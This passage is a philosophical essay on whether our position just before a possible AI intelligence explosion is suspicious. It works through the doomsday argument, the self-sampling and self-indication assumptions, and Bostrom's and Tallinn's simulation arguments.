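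Persistence matters most when events are judged by their **irreversibility**. Probes travelling at nearly the speed of light would be almost impossible to recall, and once a galaxy has moved out of reach, no later decision can bring it back. But the irreversible step is the launch, which could come long after the explosion. By Ord's figures, a civilisation could spend a million years deciding what to do and lose only one five-thousandth of the galaxies it might have reached. If it used that time well, the most important event would be the decision at the end. The explosion would be the turning point only if it settled that decision in advance, for example by killing everyone who might have taken part or by giving permanent power to a single government or machine.

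## Should we be suspicious of finding ourselves here?

Tallinn called it a privilege to be alive in this century. That can mean that our position is improbable, that it is good for us, or that it gives us influence over what happens. A lottery winner is in an improbable position that is usually good for them, but it gives them no say in anyone's future. Someone hit by a meteorite is also in an improbable position, but it is bad for them.

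Whether it is good to live just before the singularity depends on whether we survive it, and some people who work on AI think there is a serious chance that we won't. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, puts the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, puts the risk at about 50%, without giving a date. Forecasters on the public prediction site Metaculus are less pessimistic. According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), their average estimate in March 2026 was a 5% chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100, of which AI accounts for about three percentage points.

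Even if the singularity goes well, the years just before it are not obviously the best time to live. Someone born a century later would get the cures and the wealth without facing the risk. Medicine and farming have made us better off than people in Iron Age France, whose life expectancy, according to PRB's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?*, may have been only 10 or 12 years. We would be just as lucky in that respect if no intelligence explosion ever came.

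Tallinn was puzzled by the improbability of finding ourselves at this point in history. Whether we can influence what happens is a separate question, because a person can watch a great event without being able to change it.

### When to distrust a win

In Tallinn's lottery story, someone who wins at odds of 1 in 10 should be glad, but someone who wins at odds of 1 in 10^60 should assume that they have misunderstood the rules.

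Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, explains the difference:

odds of a misunderstanding after the win = odds before the win × (chance of winning if you misunderstood ÷ chance of winning if you did not)

Suppose you start with a 1 in 1,000 chance of having misunderstood the rules, and a misunderstanding would make winning practically certain. If you win when you thought your chance was 1 in 10, the chance that you misunderstood rises to only about 1 in 100. If you thought your chance was 1 in 10^60, the odds are about 10^57 to 1 that you misunderstood.

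Yet real lotteries have winners, and they are right to believe they have won, because strong enough evidence can overcome a very low prior probability. Suppose the jackpot odds are one in 100 million, and you have a one-in-a-million chance of misreading a losing ticket as the winning one. When you first see the matching numbers, a mistake is about 100 times as likely as a win. Then the lottery office checks the ticket and pays you. If only one losing ticket in a trillion would be paid, a win is now about 10,000 times as likely as a mistake.

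If the odds were 1 in 10^60, no amount of checking would help, because even careful people make mistakes far more often than that. So a lot depends on how improbable our position really is. Tallinn used 10^60 as an illustration and did not calculate our odds.

A low probability is not enough to make an event suspicious. *Fine-Tuning in Cosmology*, a chapter of Bostrom's book *Anthropic Bias* (2002), gives the example of a coin tossed a hundred times. Every possible sequence has a chance of about 1 in 10^30, but only a few, such as a hundred heads, would make us doubt the coin. Similarly, nobody is surprised when someone wins a lottery with a billion tickets. If the same person wins three lotteries with a thousand tickets each, the odds are again one in a billion, but we suspect cheating. Someone always wins the billion-ticket lottery, but a triple win is very unlikely to happen by chance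 and could easily result from cheating.

We should be suspicious of our position only if some other account of the world would make it less surprising and is not too improbable itself. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen imagined having to draw the shortest of 1,048,576 straws or be killed instantly. He thought a survivor should conclude that a benefactor had rigged the draw. Critics replied that this depends on how likely it was that anyone could rig it. If rigging was practically impossible, the survivor should attribute the result to luck.

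### Counting years and counting people

The essayist Freddie deBoer, in *The Temporal Copernican Principle*, makes the simplest case for suspicion. He supposes that humanity will last 300,000 years and asks how likely a 100-year life is to overlap with the most important period. He gives 0.33%, but 100 divided by 300,000 is 0.033%, or 1 in 3,000. Astronomers assume that Earth has no special place in the universe, and deBoer wants people who write about AI to make the same assumption about the present. He accepts that we could be living at a special time, but he calls this an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, especially because people like to think their own times are important.

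The blogger Scott Alexander, one of the writers deBoer had criticised, replied in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*. He pointed out that humanity's closest brush with self-destruction was probably a nuclear incident in 1983, during deBoer's own lifetime. By deBoer's reasoning this would be an astonishing coincidence, yet it is not surprising that it happened after the invention of nuclear weapons. The 1 in 3,000 is right only for events that are equally likely in every year. Alexander gives other ways to spread events over history:

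| Events fall evenly across | Example | Share within one modern lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Years | The largest asteroid strike | 0.03% |
| People | The greatest playwright | about 7% |
| Proportional growth in world output | The most important invention | about 20% |

After looking at several measures of technological progress, Alexander guesses there is a 15% chance that the most important advance so far fell within such a lifetime. There have been two changes as large as the agricultural and industrial revolutions, so he doubles this to get a prior of about 30% for another one in our lifetimes.

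That 30% is very rough, because it rests on two past events and estimates of output for periods without economic records. It is also the probability of a change about as large as industrialisation, while Tallinn's singularity would be far larger and has no precedent. But Alexander shows that deBoer's tiny probability comes mostly from the decision to count years.

Population figures support the same point. PRB, a demographic research organisation, estimates that about 117 billion humans had been born by 2022. More than half were born after 1 CE, in roughly the last 1% of the time our species has existed. Nearly 11% were born between 1900 and 2022, a period that makes up 0.06% of that time. The early figures are partly guesswork. Recent times would have an even larger share if we counted years of life instead of births, because life expectancy was only about ten years for most of history.

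Ordinary evidence can overcome even a prior of 1 in 3,000. Alexander notes that the chance of being born in Los Angeles is about 0.05%, but someone who can see the Hollywood sign from the maternity ward should no longer rely on that figure. A reader of deBoer's post compared the argument to quoting airline accident statistics after a wing has come off. The evidence for an intelligence explosion is much weaker than that, but we can still learn far more about whether one is coming by studying the self-improvement loop than by counting centuries.

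Alexander acknowledges that the 7% is our share only of the people who have lived so far. If humanity lasts for millions of years and trillions of people are still to come, our share of everyone who will ever live is much smaller.

### The doomsday argument

The physicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie used that gap to build an argument about how long humanity will last. *Doomsday* (2019) quotes Leslie's short version, that we should have "some reluctance to believe that we are very exceptionally early" among all humans.

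The argument depends on the self-sampling assumption (SSA), the rule that you should reason as if you were selected at random from all the actual observers in your reference class. The reference class is the set of observers you could, in the relevant sense, have been. Here it is everyone who ever lives.

*The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* (Olum, 2000) uses two possible totals for the number of humans who will ever be born, 200 billion and 200 trillion. Suppose these are the only possibilities and you think them equally likely. Your birth rank is your place in the order of all human births, and for people alive now it is near 120 billion. If you are a random member of all humans ever born, the chance of having exactly your rank is 1 in 200 billion with the smaller total and 1 in 200 trillion with the larger. Your rank is therefore a thousand times as likely with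 the smaller total. Since you began with even odds, you should now be about 99.9% sure that the total will be 200 billion.

Someone who began 90% confident of the long future would end up about 99% confident of the short one. They would have to begin about 99.9% confident of the long future to end up thinking the two equally likely.

"Doomsday" is a slightly misleading name for this, because the 80 billion births left in the short future would take roughly 600 years at the 2022 rate of about 135 million a year. An intelligence explosion could happen well within that time.

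The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reached a similar conclusion by counting years. If we are observing our species at a random moment in its history, there is a 95% chance that we are not in the first or last 2.5% of it. Humanity is about 200,000 years old, so Gott calculated that it would last at least 5,100 more years but no more than 7.8 million. The same method applied to births gives between 3 billion and 4.7 trillion more, which would take between 23 and 35,000 years at the 2022 rate. Counting people therefore makes our century look less unusual compared with the past, but it also makes a very long future look less likely.

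Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, accept a form of this reasoning. If N people ever live, and N is at least your birth rank, they take the probability of your evidence to be proportional to 1/N. They think this only mildly reduces the probability of very large values of N.

How mild it is depends on which future you have in mind. Suppose that before considering your birth rank, you think the total is equally likely to fall in any tenfold range. Afterwards, you should give about a 10% chance to a total above 1.2 trillion, and 1% to a total above 12 trillion. That leaves room for a long future on Earth. But Bostrom's figures for our local supercluster come to 10^23 people alive at once, and the chance of a total that large would be about one in a trillion. If SSA is correct, Tallinn was right to suspect he had misread the rules.

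### Born by chance or bound to exist

Olum thinks the doomsday argument leaves out a step. Before considering our birth rank, we should take into account that we exist at all, which is more likely if there are more people. This step uses the self-indication assumption (SIA), the rule that we should favour hypotheses in proportion to how many observers in our position they contain.

Olum explains the disagreement with an experiment. A researcher has a very large pool of volunteers waiting in separate rooms. She tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she puts ten of them in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and if tails, she puts a thousand in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You find yourself in a numbered room.

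If she chose all the volunteers at random, you should now be about 99% sure that the coin landed tails, because you were a hundred times as likely to be chosen in that case. If you then learn that your room number is 10 or lower, this favours heads by a hundred to one, and you are back to even odds.

Now suppose she had decided to include you however the coin landed. Then finding yourself in a room is no evidence either way, and a number of 10 or lower should make you 99% sure of heads.

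The doomsday argument assumes being born is like getting the guaranteed place, while SIA assumes it is like getting the random one. The table applies both assumptions to the two futures.

| | 200 billion births | 200 trillion births |
|---|---|---|
| Odds before any of this reasoning | 1 | 1 |
| Factor for your birth rank | 1,000 | 1 |
| **Result under SSA** | **1,000** | **1** |
| Further factor under SIA for the number of people | 1 | 1,000 |
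| **Result under SIA** | **1** | **1** |

Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority?*, gets the same result more directly. Under SIA, you weight each possible history by the number of people in it who have exactly your evidence. If that evidence includes your birth rank, the short and long histories each contain one such person, so the odds don't change.

Olum prefers the random place mainly because it could apply to everybody. If the researcher guarantees you a place and fills a thousand rooms, at most nine other people could have had the same guarantee, and the rest are there by luck. Likewise, if we all assumed we were bound to exist, most of us would be wrong.

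SSA also leads to strange predictions. Olum imagines a nearby star that has a 90% chance of exploding, which would damage Earth without killing everyone. People make a firm plan to colonise space if it explodes and to stay at home if it doesn't. If colonising space would increase the total number of people a thousandfold, then under SSA, making this plan lowers the chance of an explosion from 90% to about 0.9%. This would be true even if the star had already exploded and its light had not reached us yet.

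An intelligence explosion that leads people to settle the galaxy plays the same role as the star. If the reasoning were sound, someone who knew nothing about chips or algorithms could become almost certain that such an explosion won't happen.

*Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* argues that every view except SIA leads to predictions like this. Bostrom has defended such predictions by saying that probabilities will sometimes mislead people in unusual circumstances. The paper replies that the predictions are unreasonable whether or not they come true. Someone who felt lucky and was therefore 90% sure of heads would be unreasonable even if the coin landed heads. This seems right, and it is a good reason to doubt SSA.

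### The philosopher and the chimpanzees

SIA also has an awkward implication, which Bostrom illustrates with a case he calls the presumptuous philosopher. Physicists have two theories of the universe that fit the evidence equally well. One implies a trillion observers, and the other a trillion trillion. The physicists are about to run a cheap experiment to decide between them, but a philosopher who accepts SIA tells them not to bother, because she thinks the larger universe is a trillion times as likely. If they run the experiment anyway and the result favours the smaller universe by a million to one, she will still think the larger one is a million times as likely.

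Many philosophers reject SIA for this reason. Carlsmith agrees that it is a very bad result, but argues that SSA is just as presumptuous. Someone who uses the doomsday argument can also overrule scientists, for example on the risks from pandemics and nuclear war. He therefore thinks we should consider accepting the philosopher's conclusion. He also notes that a reasonable person would not be certain of SIA, and would be less confident than the philosopher. A harder problem is that SIA is difficult to apply if the universe might contain infinitely many observers, and Carlsmith admits that this makes its practical implications unclear.

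The main objection to SSA is that nobody has a good rule for choosing the reference class. In one of Olum's examples, God tosses a coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or the same ten people and 990 chimpanzees if it lands tails. Suppose you are one of the people. If your reference class includes chimpanzees, you should be 99% sure the coin landed heads, because if it had landed tails, you would probably have been a chimpanzee. If it doesn't include them, heads and tails are equally likely. So to estimate the odds, you would have to decide how intelligent a chimpanzee must be to belong to your reference class, even though you already know you are human.

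Your reference class has to include some people whose evidence differs from yours, as an example from Carlsmith shows. God creates ten people and tosses a coin. If it lands heads, he gives one of them a red jacket and the others blue ones, and if it lands tails, everyone gets red. If your jacket is red, you should think tails ten times as likely as heads. But if your reference class contains only people in red jackets, everyone in it has a red jacket however the coin lands, so you can learn nothing from the colour of yours. It is not clear how much the evidence of people in the class may differ from yours.

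What the doomsday argument implies about the singularity depends on whether the machines that might fill the galaxy belong to our reference class. If they don't, the argument implies only that there will not be many more beings like us. People might die out or change beyond recognition, and machines could still transform a billion galaxies.

Brewer and colleagues offer a partial solution by requiring the reference class to be at least as broad as the question. Someone in Britain who wants to know what share of the British are Welsh can't use a class that contains only the Welsh. Likewise, someone who asks how many machine minds there will be must use a class that includes machine minds, and the 1/N factor then lowers the probability of a galaxy full of them. This rule makes the choice of class less arbitrary, but the 1/N factor is the same as in SSA, so it leads to the same odd prediction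 about the star.

### "Somebody had to be early"

A common reply is that every long history has a beginning, and somebody has to live in it. On Karnofsky's timeline of the galaxy, that happens to be us. *Re Hanson's Grabby Aliens* makes the related point that you should reason from everything you know about yourself. It asks "how could you not be early?" given who your parents are, what your job is and your lack of cybernetic enhancements.

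The reply can't be right as a general rule. In Carlsmith's example, somebody wears a red jacket whether the coin lands heads or tails, but finding that you are wearing one is still good evidence for tails. SSA and SIA agree about that case. They disagree about birth rank because the same number of people have your rank in both histories, but they make up a different share of the total.

Imagine 2,000 separate histories, half with 200 billion births and half with 200 trillion. Each has exactly one person who is the 120 billionth to be born, and half of those people live in short histories. If they all bet at even odds that their history is short, half of them win. This supports SIA. But if everyone in a single history bets that they are not among the earliest 0.1%, 99.9% of them win whatever the total is, which seems to support SSA.

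Both calculations are correct, but one averages over people with your rank across many possible histories, and the other averages over people of every rank in one history. Olum notes that he, Leslie and Bostrom would all agree if God created both the small set of rooms and the large one. They disagree about whether people who might have existed should count in the same way as people who actually exist.

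The first calculation seems the better guide for someone who already knows their rank, because the second includes trillions of people who know they are not in our position. So "somebody had to be early" is a reasonable reply if SIA is roughly right, but it still requires choosing between the two assumptions.

People also object that a Cro-Magnon could have used the doomsday argument to predict, wrongly, that humanity would soon end. In an *FAQ* on the argument, Bostrom answers that the earliest people were in a very atypical situation, where we should expect probabilistic reasoning to fail. Brewer and colleagues illustrate the same point with a person from Monaco who knows nothing about the populations of countries. Under a simple prior, this person should think it 75% likely that Monaco has more people than the United States. Very few people come from Monaco, so the method misleads very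 few people.

This answers the objection, but it also means the argument's past failures and successes are little help in judging whether it is sound. In *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom estimates that he has met over a hundred objections to the argument, many of them incompatible with one another. He rejects many of the objections but considers the argument inconclusive.

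### Too important to be typical

In *Doomsday rings twice*, Mogensen (2019) rejects the argument from birth rank but accepts a similar argument from importance. Suppose we live in what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a "time of perils", when humanity can destroy itself but has not yet spread to other planets. People alive now would then have some chance of deciding whether anyone comes after them. If humanity dies out soon, we will have been among the most important 10% of people who ever lived. If it survives for a very long time, we are probably among the most important 0.01%, which is much more surprising.

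In Mogensen's example, ten billion people live during the time of perils, and the total number of people is either 100 billion or 100 trillion. Someone who began 95% confident of the larger total should end up about 98% confident of the smaller one.

Mogensen argues that the self-indication assumption (SIA) can't also offset the evidence of our importance. SIA favours a larger total population, but he thinks this has already cancelled the evidence of where and when we find ourselves, so using it again would be double counting.

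This seems to depend on considering the evidence one piece at a time. In Carlsmith's version of SIA, you count the people who have all of your evidence, including the evidence that you are important. If both histories contain the same number of these people, the odds don't change, so there is no shift to cancel.

If Mogensen is right, we could also avoid the gloomy conclusion by accepting that we have much less influence over the distant future than we think. Mogensen leans towards this view. MacAskill also thinks our era is very unlikely to be especially influential, but *The hinge of history hypothesis* (Mogensen 2022) disputes his reasons.

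### A shorter future, a mistaken theory, or nothing

Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), our early position is no reason for suspicion. The chance we assign to a long future should depend only on the evidence about AI, war, disease and space travel. People who live just before a singularity would still be rare among all the people who ever live, but their rarity would not count against the theory that we are among them.

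Under SSA, the suspicion supports a future with fewer observers. That need not mean extinction soon, since humanity could stay on Earth for centuries with a small population. The argument therefore bears mainly on the claim of cosmic importance. An intelligence explosion that was confined to a few data centres and never led to space settlement would hardly affect the number of people who ever live. But if AI systems count as observers, SSA would also count against an explosion that filled those data centres with billions of them.

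Neither assumption is clearly right, so it may be reasonable to give some weight to each. Suppose you think SSA and SIA are equally likely to be correct, and you began with even odds between 200 billion and 200 trillion births. The probability of the long future is then 0.1% under SSA and 50% under SIA, which averages to about 25%. That is half the starting probability, and it would not be much lower even if the long future contained 10^23 people. Carlsmith calls this kind of averaging naive, and there may be better methods. But the example shows that the doomsday argument can make someone almost certain of a short future only if they are already almost certain of SSA.

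The remaining possibility is that we are wrong about what kind of universe we live in. For example, Olum reports Bostrom's view that the doomsday argument fails if there are many alien civilisations, some of them long-lived. A random observer would then probably belong to one of the long-lived ones, which would cancel the evidence that our civilisation will be short-lived. Our prospects would seem to depend on aliens we might never be able to contact, which Olum finds very strange.

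Being suspicious of finding ourselves at such an unusual moment does not tell us which of our assumptions might be wrong. Space travel might be harder than Armstrong and Sandberg think, or the machines that settle the galaxy might not be observers. Tallinn preferred a third explanation, that moments like ours are common because advanced civilisations simulate them in large numbers.

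## Tallinn's answer: many simulated twenty-first centuries

Tallinn explains the idea with traffic. A slow lane holds more cars than a fast one, and drivers spend longer in it, so most memories of driving are of slow lanes. In the same way, he says, we should expect our experiences to be of kinds that the universe produces in abundance. This is close to the self-sampling assumption (SSA). The years before a singularity look like an almost empty lane, and he suggests that simulations fill it. The argument has five steps:

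1. A mind is a computation, so it would feel the same to be that mind on different hardware.
2. Identical copies of a mind can't tell which copy they are.
3. The universe is so large that it contains many copies of us.
4. Civilisations that get through a singularity run many detailed simulations of history.
5. Those simulations concentrate on the years just before a singularity.

For the first step, he argues that a computer could in principle reproduce the movements of atoms, using random numbers in place of quantum chance. A brain is made of atoms, and its function is to turn signals from the senses into signals to the muscles.

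Tallinn illustrates the second with a cartoon about Fred, a programmer who spends two nights at a sleep laboratory. On the first night a machine makes an exact copy of Fred and his room, and on the second night it merges the copy with the original. Fred remembers a single dull day of reading. Tallinn thinks it would be absurd to ask which room Fred was in that day, because he was in both.

The third step rests on measurements of radiation from the early universe, which suggest that the universe is far larger than the part we can see, and perhaps infinite. An infinite universe would make it hard to say that any experience is rare, because one could pair off the rare experiences with the common ones and never run out of either. Tallinn replies that we lose lotteries more often than we win them, so frequency must mean something even in an infinite universe. Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation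 Argument FAQ*, suggests defining the frequency of a kind of observation as the value that its share of all observations within a sphere around some point approaches as the sphere grows. Carlsmith warns that this method has serious problems, though cosmologists also need a measure of this kind.

### Bostrom's three possibilities

The fourth step comes from Bostrom's *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (2003). A "posthuman" civilisation, in this paper, has most of the technology that known physics allows. An ancestor simulation reproduces the entire mental history of humankind. Bostrom argues that at least one of these propositions is true:

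1. Almost no civilisations at our level reach the posthuman stage.
2. Almost no posthuman civilisations want to run ancestor simulations.
3. Almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation.

The argument depends on simulations using little of the simulators' computing power. Bostrom estimates that an ancestor simulation would take between 10^33 and 10^36 operations, while a computer with the mass of a planet could perform 10^42 every second. (His assumption of 100 billion people living 50 years each gives a total about ten times higher, but this doesn't affect the argument.) The simulators would save computation by leaving out most of the world. They could omit the inside of the Earth, for example, and fill in microscopic detail only when somebody uses an electron microscope.

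Let f_P be the fraction of civilisations that become posthuman, f_I the fraction of those that are interested in ancestor simulations, and N the average number that each interested civilisation runs. The fraction of people like us who live in simulations is then:

f_sim = (f_P × f_I × N) ÷ (f_P × f_I × N + 1)

Suppose N is a million. If one civilisation in a hundred becomes posthuman, and one in a hundred of those is interested, f_sim is 100/101, or about 99%. It would fall to a half if only one civilisation in a million both became posthuman and was interested.

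The formula assumes that the civilisations that run simulations had about as many people in their early history as those that don't. Carlsmith gives a case where this fails. One civilisation has ten people and runs a thousand simulations of them, while another has a billion people and runs none. The share of people who are simulated is 99.8% according to the formula, but the true figure is about 0.001%.

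The third proposition is about the world. To draw a conclusion about ourselves from it, Bostrom (2009) adds a principle of indifference in *The Simulation Argument*. If a fraction x of people with experiences like ours live in simulations, and we have no information about which group we belong to, we should assign a probability of x to living in one. Bostrom compares this to reasoning about a stretch of DNA with no visible effects. If 30% of people carry it, you should think it 30% likely that you do, even though its carriers differ from you in other ways. He considers this a much weaker assumption than the one behind the doomsday argument, which requires us to reason as if we might have lived at any time, even though we know the date.

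In 2003 Bostrom suggested dividing our confidence roughly evenly among the three propositions. He now gives a "substantial probability" to our living in a simulation but declines to name a number. Tallinn rejects the first two propositions. He finds it too pessimistic to suppose that practically all human civilisations in a vast universe die out early. He also doubts that posthumans would all lose interest in history. Scientists already run ever larger simulations of the cosmos, he argues, and even a superintelligence might have to simulate things to predict them. These last two points are weak evidence for ancestor simulations, because a simulation of galaxies contains no people, and a superintelligence might make its predictions with simplified models that contain none either.

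### Looking for someone to talk to

Bostrom's argument doesn't explain why we live near a singularity, because posthumans might be just as interested in simulating ancient Rome. Tallinn adds a motive for them to concentrate on our period.

Tallinn imagines a superintelligence long after its own singularity. It would like to talk to other superintelligences, but they are so far away that a message would take ages to arrive, or would never arrive. If every mind is a computation, it could instead run a copy of a distant superintelligence and talk to that. If the distant one also ran a copy of the first, the result could be indistinguishable from a real conversation.

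The superintelligence doesn't know which other superintelligences exist, so it has to search through the physically possible ones by simulating the histories that would produce them. Many of these histories begin the same way, so it uses what programmers call a tree search to avoid computing the same past twice. It runs one history until a superintelligence appears, backs up a little, changes something and runs the history forward again. Then it backs up further and repeats.

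Suppose a simulation covers the century before a singularity, and the history splits in two every ten years. The first decade runs once, the second twice, the third four times, and the tenth 512 times. That makes 1,023 simulated decades, which produce 512 superintelligences. Running the 512 histories separately would take 5,120 decades, so branching saves about four-fifths of the computation.

The last decade accounts for 512 of the 1,023, or just over half, and the last three decades account for 88%. If the tree began with the first humans 300,000 years ago and split at the same rate, the last decade would still account for half. In a single history of that length, without branching, it would account for one part in 30,000. If most people live in trees like this, it is not surprising that we find a singularity approaching.

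But the search needs much better simulations than Bostrom's. His shortcuts only have to convince the people inside, whereas a superintelligence that wants to know which minds would really arise has to get the history right. It also has to run each branch until a superintelligence appears, and that part may take the most computing power. Bostrom notes that simulators could save computing power by stopping simulated civilisations from using too much of it, or by ending them soon after they begin to. If these simulators did that, many branches might stop just before producing a superintelligence to talk to.

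### Too early for the tree

If the number of simulated histories doubles at each split, half of all simulated moments fall in the last interval between splits. So the shorter that interval, the closer we should expect to be to the singularity. The table assumes the singularity is ten years away.

| Time between splits | Share of simulated moments that come at least ten years before the singularity |
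|---|---|
| 10 years | about 1 in 2 |
| 1 year | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 month | about 1 in 10^36 |
| 1 day | about 1 in 10^1,099 |

Tallinn compares the search to erasing the last frame of a video and drawing it differently, then erasing the last two frames, and so on. That suggests very short intervals, so people in such a tree should expect to be a fraction of a second from the singularity. By his lottery rule, anyone who is still years away should conclude that they are not in that kind of tree.

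A tree that splits every decade or so avoids this problem, but we have no independent reason to expect that spacing. Late splits save the most computation but produce minds with almost identical histories. A superintelligence that wanted a variety of companions might make most of its changes thousands of years earlier. In that case, the twenty-first century would be hardly more common in its simulations than the eleventh.

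It is also unclear why the simulators would put most of their effort into the time before a singularity, since the minds they want to meet exist only afterwards. If the conversations contained a million times as many moments as the histories leading up to them, moments like ours would again be one in a million. A superintelligence might need to simulate some origins to learn what other minds are like, but that does not explain why it would put more effort into them than into the conversations.

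Tallinn avoids this difficulty by counting only human experiences, but SSA provides no good rule for choosing this reference class. Carlsmith points out that if the class also includes later minds, SSA may count against a universe full of simulations. The civilisations that run the simulations probably have more citizens than simulated people, and those citizens would know that they lived in an advanced civilisation. Someone picked at random from such a universe would therefore probably not be in a position like ours.

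### What the self-indication assumption adds

Stuart Armstrong, who helped design the plan for reaching other galaxies, examined the tree using the self-indication assumption (SIA). He points out that SIA favours large populations only to the extent that they come with more people in exactly your position.

He illustrates this with a population that starts at 3 and changes once before the present and once after it. Each time it rises by one, falls by one or stays the same, with equal probability. That gives nine possible histories. SIA weights each by its present population, so a history with 4 people now gets a probability of 4/27, one with 3 gets 3/27, and one with 2 gets 2/27.

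If you learn that the population was 3 in the past and will be 3 in the future, you should think it is most likely 4 now. But if you learn that it is 4 now, then 3, 4 and 5 are equally likely for the future, just as they would be without SIA. Once you know how many people are in your position, SIA doesn't change your predictions about the future.

Armstrong then compares five possible worlds, W1 to W5. In W1 we are at the last stage of a tree, with eight civilisations at our stage. The other figures in the table follow if each tree doubles at every stage, and if W1 and the worlds without branching all have four stages.

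| World | Civilisations at our stage | Civilisations at all stages | Share at our stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| W1: tree, and we are at the last stage | 8 | 15 | 53% |
| W2: the same tree with one more stage after ours | 8 | 31 | 26% |
| W3: tree with a stage after ours, but the same total as W1 | 4 | 15 | 27% |
| W4: no branching, with as many at our stage as W1 | 8 | 32 | 25% |
| W5: no branching, with the same total as W1 | about 4 | 15 | 25% |

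SIA uses only the first column of numbers. It roughly halves the probability of W3 and W5 relative to the others, but doesn't favour W1 over W2 or W4. So SIA alone gives us no reason to think we are at the end of a tree, or in a tree at all.

To favour W1, Armstrong needs a prior (the probabilities assigned before any of this reasoning) that makes larger total populations less likely. This prior counts against W2 and W4 because of their size, and SIA counts against W3 and W5. The prior must also make certain other worlds very improbable. For example, superintelligences might simulate only people near a singularity and use statistics for everything earlier. Such a world would have a small total population and a great many people in our position, so it would otherwise be favoured. A world where a superintelligence did nothing except simulate you, over and over, would be favoured even more.

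If each world's prior is inversely proportional to its total population, SIA gives it a weight equal to its share in the last column. SSA gives the same weights directly when its reference class is everyone in the table. W1 is then about twice as likely as each of the others, which modestly supports the tree. Under SIA, however, our early position is not suspicious, so there is nothing for the tree to explain. Under SSA, our position does need explaining, but the tree explains it only if we leave everyone who lives after the singularity out of the reference class.

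### Evidence from inside a simulation

Any argument of this kind casts doubt on its own evidence. Bostrom's estimates of computing power come from physics that we learned by observing our surroundings. If we live in a simulation, we may learn little from those observations about the world that contains the computer. Carlsmith calls this the self-undermining objection and shows how much confidence the argument can require. Suppose you are 99% sure that computing power is as plentiful as Bostrom thinks, and that you have a one-third chance of living in a simulation if it is and are certain to live in one if it isn't. Then, assuming you live in a simulation, you have to be 97% sure that computing power is plentiful in a world you have never seen.

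He adds that the argument relies selectively on our science. Our evidence that the stars are real seems at least as good as our evidence about planet-sized computers, but Bostrom's simulations require relatively little computing power partly because they don't include real stars.

Bostrom replies that if we live in a simulation, the third proposition is true, and if we don't, our evidence is reliable and the original argument applies. This is a reasonable defence of the claim that at least one of the three propositions is true, but it doesn't help us decide how likely the third is.

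Tallinn's version seems more open to doubt than Bostrom's, because it also assumes that telescope observations are accurate about the size of the universe. That assumption has some support, since a superintelligence looking for minds elsewhere in its own universe would have good reason to copy that universe's physics. But this assumes that Tallinn is right about what the simulators want.

Carlsmith thinks there is a better kind of simulation argument, which he calls Type 2. Unlike Type 1 arguments, including Bostrom's, it doesn't rely on claims about computing power. Its conclusion is only that you can't reasonably believe both that nearly everyone with experiences broadly like yours lives in a simulation and that you don't. For example, you can give a probability of at most one in a million to the possibility that simulated people outnumber the others by 999,999 to one and you are one of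 the others.

To illustrate this, he imagines a scientist in a white room who is about to press a button that will create a billion simulated people. Each will have exactly the scientist's experiences, including the belief that they are about to press the button. Carlsmith says that in the scientist's position he would be uncomfortable assuming he was the original, even if each simulated person saw a slightly different pattern of random specks of light.

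The specks matter here because the people in Tallinn's tree, unlike Fred's double, are not exact copies. They live through histories different from ours, and many may belong to other species. Carlsmith suspects the argument still applies if humanity plans to simulate only squid people, because some other species could just as easily have simulated humans who wrongly believe they will one day simulate squid people.

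A Type 2 argument avoids the problem of untrustworthy evidence, but it doesn't establish how many simulations there are. Someone who began 20% sure that most people like us live in simulations could accept a 20% chance of living in one, or decide that such simulations must be much rarer than they had thought. Carlsmith is not sure where we should end up, though he finds the second response dogmatic, like insisting that the scientist's button must be broken. Tallinn has more to show, since he needs both that advanced civilisations run simulations and that most of these are searches for other minds.

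### Acting like Napoleon

If the tree exists, our position is ordinary, but for most copies of us the singularity happens inside a computer and is not a cosmic event. A real singularity may have transformed the universe containing that computer long ago. Tallinn's answer therefore gives up most of what made our moment seem like a privilege.

Still, Tallinn says that this is "not a license to go crazy". He gives two reasons to behave as if the world were physical. First, simulators presumably care about their results, so we can affect their world. Second, some of our copies really are physical, and since they do whatever we do, their choices have cosmic consequences. He quotes an argument from Michael Vassar, one of the people he credits for the ideas in the talk. If you think you are Napoleon, but know that most people who think so are in mental institutions, you should still behave like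 the real Napoleon, because if you are him, your actions matter a lot.

The tree weakens the argument about simulators. A tree search is meant to try alternatives, so if we build a friendly superintelligence, a neighbouring branch may build a hostile one, and the simulators will see both. Our choice would then make little difference to what they learn. It would still matter to everyone in our own branch, because simulated people can suffer and be happy if a mind is a computation.

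We also don't know what the simulators would want from us. According to *A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026), the economist Robin Hanson advises people who might be in a simulation to live more for today, try to be more entertaining and care less about others. The paper argues in reply that what we should do depends on the simulation's purpose. An audience might reward drama, while a superintelligence looking for company might prefer civilisations that produce good neighbours. Bostrom thinks Hanson's considerations may be sound but are weak, and that other considerations partly outweigh them. He recommends brushing your teeth, getting enough sleep and being kind to people and animals.

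The Napoleon argument is stronger, but whether it works can depend on the number of simulations. Suppose there are a million simulated copies of you for every physical one. Kindness to a neighbour does some good in all of them, so the case for it doesn't change. The number of copies matters when the benefit comes after a simulation would have ended, as it does for people who might live in other galaxies. A sacrifice for their sake involves a loss in every copy but a benefit only in the physical one, so the benefit has to be more than a million times the loss. You get the same threshold if you ignore your copies and give yourself a one-in-a-million chance of being physical.

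If 10^23 people could live in our supercluster of galaxies, even a small influence on their future could pass that test. But the number of branches in a tree grows exponentially, so after 100 splits there would be about 10^30 simulated histories for each physical one, which would outweigh almost any benefit to 10^23 people.

However, a physical singularity also affects the computers that run those histories. If each physical history leads to 10^30 simulated ones, people who influence a physical singularity influence at least the computing power needed to run them all, so the number of copies roughly cancels out of the comparison. The stakes are larger if simulations of people like us use only a small part of the total computing power. If they use one-millionth of it, the future would be worth about a million times as much as all the simulated histories together, provided that the rest was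 used equally well.

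## Do people alive now have unusual influence?

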